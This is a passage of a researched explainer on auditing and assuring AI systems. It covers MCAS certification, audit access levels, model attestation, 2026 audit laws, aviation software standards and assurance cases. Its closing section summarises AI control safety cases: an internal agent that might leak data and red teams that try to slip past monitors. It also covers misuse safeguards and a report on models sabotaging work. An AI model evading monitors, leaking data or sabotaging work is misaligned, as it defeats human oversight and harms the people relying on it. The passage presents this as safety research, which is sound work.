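During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have exposed the danger. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing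 employees who did the FAA's work.

A committee of the House of Representatives investigated what the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. Several of those employees learned of this, and none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

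Inquiries disagreed about whether delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall, and the FAA could hardly do without the manufacturers' expertise. At the end of that year Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve individually the manufacturers' employees who act for it. The case shows two separate weaknesses. Boeing's employees lacked independence, and the FAA's independent engineers lacked the information those employees had.

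### Why auditors need more than inputs and outputs

Most outsiders can examine an AI model only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, which is called black-box access. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin. There are at least three possible reasons:

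- The model doesn't know how.
- It knows, but its training taught it to refuse.
- It would answer, but a separate filter blocks the reply.

A system may withhold dangerous information because a filter blocks it, because the model was trained to refuse, or because the model lacks the knowledge. An auditor with black-box access may be unable to tell which, and the difference matters a great deal if somebody steals the model and runs it without the filter. With more access, she can switch the filter off. If the model still refuses, she can train it briefly on examples of compliance to find out whether it has the knowledge.

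Casper and colleagues call access to the weights and internal activity "white-box", and partial access "grey-box". White-box access lets auditors calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, so they can find attacks much faster than by trial and error. They can also look for problems that rarely affect outputs. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data, design documents and the company's own test results. Auditors need it to find out which results the company left out.

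The main argument against deep access is that it could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs their white-box methods without giving them the weights. Accountants and prospective buyers already examine confidential records under similar conditions.

Even deep access to one model can give auditors a misleading picture of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen, such as when a company runs an internal version of its model with far broader permissions than the public one, or when its public service has excellent safeguards but its stored weights are easy to steal. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions.

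### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What auditors examine | Example of a conclusion | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | one system, for a few weeks to a few months, mostly through black-box access | they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | abilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
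| AAL-2, moderate | one or more systems and wider company practice, for months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | they reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release procedure | problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | all of the company's activities, for years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | the company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
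| AAL-4, very high | the same, with tamper-evident hardware records, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | the company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels measure confidence in a finding, so an audit at a high level could conclude very confidently that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, and the example conclusion for that level is a test record. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit of the 737 MAX might have noticed that documents about MCAS were missing, if the auditors had sampled that part of the aircraft.

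In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, with investment in standard methods and in protecting company secrets, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 seemed at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, but with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

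### Showing which model the auditors tested

An auditor who tests a model through the company's servers can't tell whether customers get the same one. Publishing the weights would let anyone compare them, but it would also give the model away. The company can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the weights. Any change to the weights almost certainly changes the hash, and working out the weights from the hash is practically impossible.

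The hash alone doesn't show which model produced an answer. One way to connect the two is hardware attestation:

1. A special processor loads the model into a protected area, called a secure enclave, and calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
2. The auditor's questions run inside the enclave.
3. The processor signs the answers and the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
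4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one.

If the processors that serve customers produce signatures too, anyone can check that they have loaded the same model. The enclave can also hide the auditor's questions from the company, so that the company can't train the model to give the right answers. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried such a set-up on Nvidia hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in real use.

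This method adds the processor to the trusted base. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a computer's memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI company that wanted to deceive its auditors might well have. At AAL-4, auditors would therefore take some chips apart to look for tampering.

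A zero-knowledge proof connects an answer to a hash without relying on special hardware. It convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

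For a neural network, the statement to be proved is "the model with this hash gives this output for this input". In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues produced such proofs for a language model with 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes each. At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 test questions would take one machine about ten days. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, so they apply to a copy of the network converted to use it.

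Neither method shows that the tests were any good or that the company reported them all. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give an example from a survey of web addresses. For 74 of them, the tool recorded exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. A signed hash of such a record would be authentic but cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. A company could also publish the hash of its full test plan before testing starts, so that auditors would notice if 19 of 20 trials went missing.

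### Commitments and laws in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, so an auditor may start work before those standards exist.

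The external auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended. This is closer to verification than to validation, because a control can work as intended and still be too weak. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One company could therefore commission a three-week AAL-1 audit and another a much deeper one, and both would have kept their promise.

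Illinois has gone further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year. The main rules are:

- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results.
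- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail.
- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

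Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The audit checks compliance with the Act, which requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for catastrophic risks. The plan must cover certain topics, but the developer decides which model abilities count as dangerous. An auditor could honestly report full compliance with a plan that sets the threshold too high.

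California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One sets up a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI systems. The other, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. Neither law's summary mentions requiring developers to commission an audit.

The EU's AI Act also relies mainly on developers to assess their own systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model and test it adversarially, but not to hire an outside auditor. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the system's provider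 carries out the required assessment. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside assessment, such as medical devices.

### Paying, finding and keeping up with auditors

Under the accord and the Illinois law, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if no payment depends on the result. The usual reply is that auditors also have a reputation to protect, but that did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company engaged in fraud. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's later collapse in support of the reputation argument.

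Better evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings measured again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to check again than a judgement about an AI company's safety plan.

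Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from the auditee on a scale from 0 to 3. A separate organisation paid by the auditee scores 2. To score 3, the auditor must be appointed and paid by another party and have enforceable rights of access. Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the auditee pay the auditor at AAL-3 and above. They also want a body that audits the auditors, as the United States has for accounting firms.

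Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for large developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. Qualified people are harder to find, and many of them work or have recently worked for the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would make the shortage worse for a while. They also suggest that auditors form consortia and subcontract specialised work, and that the field create an accreditation programme.

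AI could do some of the work, but an AI auditor may have the same blind spots as the model it examines. If the model and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula for the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two auditors each miss a fault with probability 10%, the probability that both miss it is 1% if their misses are independent and 5.5% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more auditors of the same type helps little. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, any number of auditors is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. They regard a person who repeats an important check as independent of the models, though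 people and models may still find the same faults difficult to detect.

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected to the Illinois law for a different reason. It was concerned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" determinations. Deciding whether a company "substantially complied" is highly subjective, as is much of financial auditing. Checking whether the company ran the tests it describes, or whether the tested model is the deployed one, is less so, and auditors could keep such findings separate from their opinions.

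Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A company might give its model a new tool or relax a filter without changing the weights, so the hash of the weights would still match. The researchers want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Software would monitor for changes in settings and behaviour, auditors would review each major release or serious incident, and a full examination once or twice a year would cover things that change more slowly, such as management and safety culture. The annual audit in Illinois suits this last category fairly well, since it mainly concerns a company's procedures. But a customer who reads the published report may be using a model built after the audit.

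## How safety-critical engineering combines the evidence

Proofs, filters, tests, monitors and audits each support only part of a safety claim. Engineers of aircraft, reactors and railways have long had to combine such evidence to decide whether a system may go into service. Aviation has an especially detailed method for software. Its main standard is DO-178, which an industry committee first published in 1982. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the current version, DO-178C.

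### How aviation accepts conventional software

The work starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm. In a common method called HAZOP, engineers ask what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. For example, the hospital robot may hit someone if its braking command is late, whereas a late "delivery complete" message makes a nurse wait. The engineers change the design to remove or reduce each hazard, then repeat the analysis because the change may have added new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out, for instance, that a fire-suppression system can itself fail.

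The worst consequence of a failure determines how much evidence the developers need. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* explains that the analysis of these consequences comes before development and sets a level for each part of the system, from A, the strictest, to E. The level depends on how people use the software. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation standards, software whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C on a small private one.

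DO-178C doesn't tell developers which programming language or design method to use. FAA's *AC 20-115D*, an American regulatory circular, describes its contents as objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that developers must produce. Much of this evidence concerns traceability. Engineers must be able to follow every requirement to the code and tests that belong to it, and back again. For the robot's filter, part of the chain could be:

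- System requirement: the robot stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle.
- Software requirement: brake if the measured distance is 1.9 m or less, or if the sensor reports a fault.
- Code: a single "if" statement with these two conditions.
- Tests: distances of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 m, each with and without a sensor fault.

Developers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run, which is called structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For the filter's "if" statement, three tests are enough: a distant obstacle with no fault, a near obstacle with no fault, and a distant obstacle with a fault.

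If the tests never reach some code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Measuring coverage therefore helps developers find things the program does that nobody asked for.

Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has allowed developers to replace some tests with proofs. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation found this cost-effective. Airbus, for example, uses formal analysis to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most stack memory it can use. Tests could show only the highest values that occurred during testing.

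DO-333 requires developers to justify that their method is sound and to state and justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real processor. They also need a substitute for structural coverage, since a proof doesn't run the code. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, developers who replace unit tests with proofs must also show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, that data doesn't flow anywhere unintended, and that the program contains no unnecessary code. They can do this with a combination of proofs and reviews. NASA expected developers to need more guidance than DO-333 gives, so it paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce the worked examples in *DO-333 Case Studies*.

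DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software that meets its objectives. Regulators accept level A software for functions that should fail at most once in a billion hours, but that rate isn't calculated from the objectives. Bloomfield and Rushby think the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the approach. That record comes from conventional software, so it is weak evidence that the same steps would work for a neural network.

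### Which steps a trained network breaks

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* goes through the steps that fail. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote it, work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company.

The first difficulty is specifying the requirements. Nobody can write a rule defining which patterns of pixels show a person, so developers train the network on labelled photographs, and part of the requirement exists only in that data. Traceability also fails, because engineers can't identify the weights that make the network recognise someone in a wheelchair.

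Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result is useless. The network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and they all run for every photograph. One photograph can therefore give 100% coverage, even if the network labels it wrongly. It is also hard to find unintended behaviour in unusual situations or to show that the network will do well on new data. Developers also train the network on powerful computers and then convert it for a much smaller one on the aircraft, which can change its behaviour.

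Hazard analysis and whole-system tests still apply to a system that contains a neural network, and DO-178C still applies to the program that does the network's arithmetic. But a developer can meet every DO-178C objective for that program and have almost no evidence about whether the network recognises people.

### What current guidance puts in their place

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to fill this gap with "learning assurance". They have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained network performs well enough on new and slightly altered inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main replacements:

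- Developers write requirements for the data as well as the function, including which conditions the examples must cover and how accurate the labels must be.
- They record which data and training run produced each version of the network, so that an engineer can trace a fault back to them.
- They test the network on separate data and estimate how much worse it will do on inputs it hasn't seen.
- They show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer hasn't made it worse.

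These steps can reveal many mistakes, but the evidence about performance is statistical. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.03% per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so this limit allows about 11 errors an hour. Most may do no harm because the next image corrects them, but the test can't show that.

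EASA's initial policy fits this limitation. It accepts only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and it excludes software at level A or B. It also doesn't lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

Most of this guidance was still provisional in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but a summary EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference lists only the first. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of its technical guidance and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. Meanwhile, EASA handles individual applications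 through special conditions.

EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a stage for the learned component between the design of the whole system and the existing software and hardware standards. Its first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE consulted on a draft in summer 2025 and hoped to publish the standard in the third quarter of 2026. The committee's page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

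The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers make a network and too little on the finished network. It wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The concern is reasonable because a careful process can still produce a bad network.

The FAA has also worked from real applications instead of waiting for a standard. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is at level D. Collins described the conditions of use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how to show that the network complies with existing rules. The agreement is a useful precedent for advisory tools, but it doesn't show how to approve a network that flies the aircraft.

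The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It addresses safety requirements for AI components, the data used to develop them, the argument that they are safe, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), an interim document that ISO must review within three years, by the end of 2027.

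Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, wrote AMLAS, a method for any industry. Developers start with the hazards of the whole system and work through the network's requirements, data, training and testing to its deployment, filling in a standard argument with their own evidence at each stage. For example, they turn "the robot notices people in time" into one requirement for how often the network must find a person at a given distance, and another for the lighting, clothing and postures in which it must do so. AMLAS is voluntary guidance, although the committee for the joint aviation standard has drawn on it. In 2025 York researchers proposed a version for reinforcement learning.

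### Assurance cases and their defeaters

DO-178C lists what developers must do but doesn't explain why doing it makes software safe enough. In an assurance case, the developers write out that explanation. British regulators have required such cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "this robot is safe enough for these corridors". Developers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also give an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

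Bloomfield and Rushby divide the technical work into three tasks, once the engineers have shown that the system's requirements would keep people safe:

- **Intent:** show that the specification meets the requirements. For the robot, braking at 1.9 m must be enough to prevent a collision, given the assumptions about floors and sensors.
- **Correctness:** show that the system as built meets the specification, so that the filter really does brake at 1.9 m.
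- **Innocuity:** show that anything in the system that doesn't come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. If a programmer installs a whole software library to use two of its functions, the others mustn't be able to delay the brakes.

The filter is simple enough for all three tasks, but the network that steers the robot isn't, because nobody can tell which of its behaviours come from the requirements and which are accidents of training. The safety case therefore has to rely on the network as little as possible.

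Critics say that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous.

The standard example of a failed safety case is that of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious fire risks, and that competent work on it would have prevented the loss. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

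Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, Assurance 2.0, responds to this criticism by making the search for defeaters part of the work. Suppose a reviewer points out that the braking tests used new tyres. The engineers test worn tyres and find that the robot needs more room to stop. They add a rule for replacing tyres and keep both the doubt and their answer in the record. If they can't resolve a doubt, they have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They aim for an indefeasible case, which means that no new information they can reasonably foresee would change the decision.

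This is better than a case that contains only favourable evidence, but the engineers could still record weak objections and overlook serious ones. A short list of defeaters may mean the system is good or that nobody looked hard. People outside the project are more likely to find uncomfortable objections, which is one reason safety standards impose independence rules.

### A small case for the hospital robot

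Suppose the hospital will accept the robot if it hits a stationary person at most once in a million hours of operation. Call a command "dangerous" if it would lead to such a collision unless the filter stepped in. The engineers could divide the top claim as follows:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | Observation that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the filter brakes at 1.9 m, the robot stops in time | proof | the brakes, floor and sensor perform as the proof assumes | a measured stop longer than the proof allows |
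| Every motor command passes through the filter | enforcement: the only wire to the motors comes from the filter | nobody fits a bypass | the motors receive a command that the filter did not send |
| The network gives at most one dangerous command per 1,000 hours | tests: 3,000 hours without one | later use resembles the tests, and the network stays the same | too many dangerous commands in the filter's log |
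| The filter fails at most once in 10,000 dangerous commands | tests: 30,000 staged commands without a failure | staged commands resemble real ones | a single failure, until further tests bring the limit down again |
| The robot slows down on slippery floors | monitor: a brake test every 5 m | nobody gets in the way before the next test | a skid just after the robot has passed a brake test |
| The robots run the software that the engineers proved and tested | audit: an outside engineer compares the versions | nobody changes the software after her visit | a version that doesn't match |
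| The filter is no more likely to fail when the network does | audit: an outside engineer reviews the design | she has found every shared cause | one fault that affects both |

The case needs both the proof, which covers every speed and distance in its range, and the tests, which cover the real brakes and wiring. If an observation forces the engineers to withdraw one subclaim, the top claim loses its support until they repair the case, even if the robot hasn't hit anyone.

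Small doubts also add up. The two test results each have 95% confidence. If each of the other five subclaims has at most a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the seven is false could be as high as 20%.

Software can help maintain a case like this. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe an assurance case for a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. They propose monitors that mark a claim as "reopened" when one of its assumptions fails or when confidence in it falls below a set level. They have built the part that rewrites the argument when the results of one verification tool change, but have not yet demonstrated the monitors.

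Vin and colleagues built a tool that calculates what a combination of evidence supports. It accepts proofs, simulated tests and manufacturers' guarantees, and it records which results depend on which evidence. They applied it to a car that measures distance with three sensors. By simulating only the conditions that the guarantees didn't cover, they got a stronger result than testing the whole car would have given with the same computing budget. The result still assumes that the manufacturers' guarantees are true and that the simulator resembles real roads.

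### When one fault defeats two safeguards

The last subclaim in the robot's table matters more than it may seem to. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the filter independently fails once in 10,000 such commands, the collision rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is ten times better than the hospital requires. But suppose the filter uses the same camera as the network, and 1% of dangerous commands come from a camera error that also blinds the filter. The filter is then certain to fail on those commands, and the rate is

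(10⁻³ × 0.01) + (10⁻³ × 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour.

This is about a hundred times worse than the first figure and ten times worse than the hospital allows. Improving the rest of the filter would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk now comes from the camera.

The 30,000 tests could easily have missed this, because they relied on the false assumption that staged commands resemble real ones. If the engineers fed dangerous commands into the filter while the camera was working normally, the filter could pass every time. In real use, it would fail on about one dangerous command in 100, because camera faults cause some of those commands.

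To meet the hospital's limit, the shared error would have to cause less than about 0.09% of dangerous commands. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 3,300 real dangerous commands without a shared failure. At one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, that would take one robot about 380 years of operation.

Testing can't feasibly show that failures are independent, as Butler and Finelli argued. Bloomfield and Rushby add that there is no strong reason to believe they are, because some situations are hard for every system. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event. A second network with a different design might not have handled it either.

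John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption for conventional software in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. In fact, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed together.

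Knight and Leveson later found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The programmers were students and the program was small, so we can't use the tenfold difference to predict how much failures would overlap in an aircraft or a robot. But the experiment shows that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates of their programs. Failures may well overlap more between two networks trained on the same photographs than between two programs that people wrote separately.

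Nuclear engineers have the same concern. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2026 review in which Liu and Ma identify the main worry about digital control systems as a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to use different designs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a common arrangement with three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the first two fail. The safety argument relies on the shutdown system and doesn't multiply the three failure rates together. The other two layers save money by making shutdowns rarer.

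Giving the robot's filter a laser scanner instead of a camera would remove the camera as a shared cause of failure, but others may remain. A scanner that measures distances at knee height could miss a person lying on the floor, and the network could miss the same person if its training photographs showed only people standing or sitting.

Another approach is to argue that the filter has no faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how this can avoid the assumption that the network and the filter fail independently. A fault-free filter never fails, so it can't fail when the network does. Suppose the assessor knows that the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the filter has any fault. The chance of a collision in any given hour is then at most one in a million, even if a faulty filter would always fail together with the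 network. This works only for a filter simple enough to plausibly be fault-free, which excludes one that uses a neural network to recognise people. The claim also has to cover the filter's sensor.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

AI researchers usually call assurance cases "safety cases". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives several reasons why traditional safety cases don't fit current models. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to judge its output against. And when a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

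Hazard analysis is also much harder for a general-purpose model, because each new use people find for it can bring new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions to HAZOP, such as what would happen if an output were a lie, or were biased or offensive. For a system that gives medical advice, engineers can work through these questions for each type of advice. They can also prevent the system from answering questions about weapons, which it never needs to do.

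Researchers have therefore written safety cases for one danger at a time. In late 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model can't give attackers significant help with hacking. Developers identify the ways a model could help, then choose test tasks for each. If the model fails tasks easier than a real attack, it presumably can't carry out the real attack either. An obvious defeater is that the testers didn't get the model's best performance out of it. This kind of argument also stops working once a model becomes good at the tasks.

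Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to that template in 2025. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence in the claims. To make such estimates easier to reproduce, they introduced a version of the Delphi method that uses language models. The method normally collects separate estimates from human experts. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

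Two other types of case don't depend on the model being incapable. In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a case for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak confidential data. The developers assume that the agent may be hostile. A red team chooses the agent's behaviour and tries to get past the company's monitors. If the red team rarely succeeds, and the agent is no better at this than the red team, the agent would rarely succeed either. The structure is similar to the robot's filter, but the main evidence is a series of attacks, so the argument depends on how good the red team is.

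Later that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues worked out a safety case for the misuse of a model. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, and a mathematical model converts this into an estimate of the risk. The company repeats the calculation after release, so a new, easier attack can raise the estimate and lead to stronger safeguards. The estimate relies on guesses about how many people would try to cause harm and how soon they would give up.

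AI companies have started to use such arguments in real decisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before releasing any model that reached one of its thresholds for dangerous abilities, and would extend this to some large internal uses. In October, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models would sabotage people's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but criticised parts of the argument. Assurance 2.0 calls for this kind of outside criticism, although here Anthropic chose the reviewer.

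*A Structured Approach* offers templates for AI systems in general, including models that change after release. Its worked example, however, is a system with a specific function, helping a government evaluate bids for contracts. People already do this job, so the developers can compare the system's decisions with theirs.

None of these cases for general-purpose models relies on a proof about the model's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise a mismatch between the dangers some AI developers describe and the evidence they offer. They suggest that if a system could threaten human existence, a tolerable failure rate might be one in 10¹², a thousand times stricter than the aviation target. Developers who speak of such risks often rely on tests and red teams without first working out how the harm could occur.
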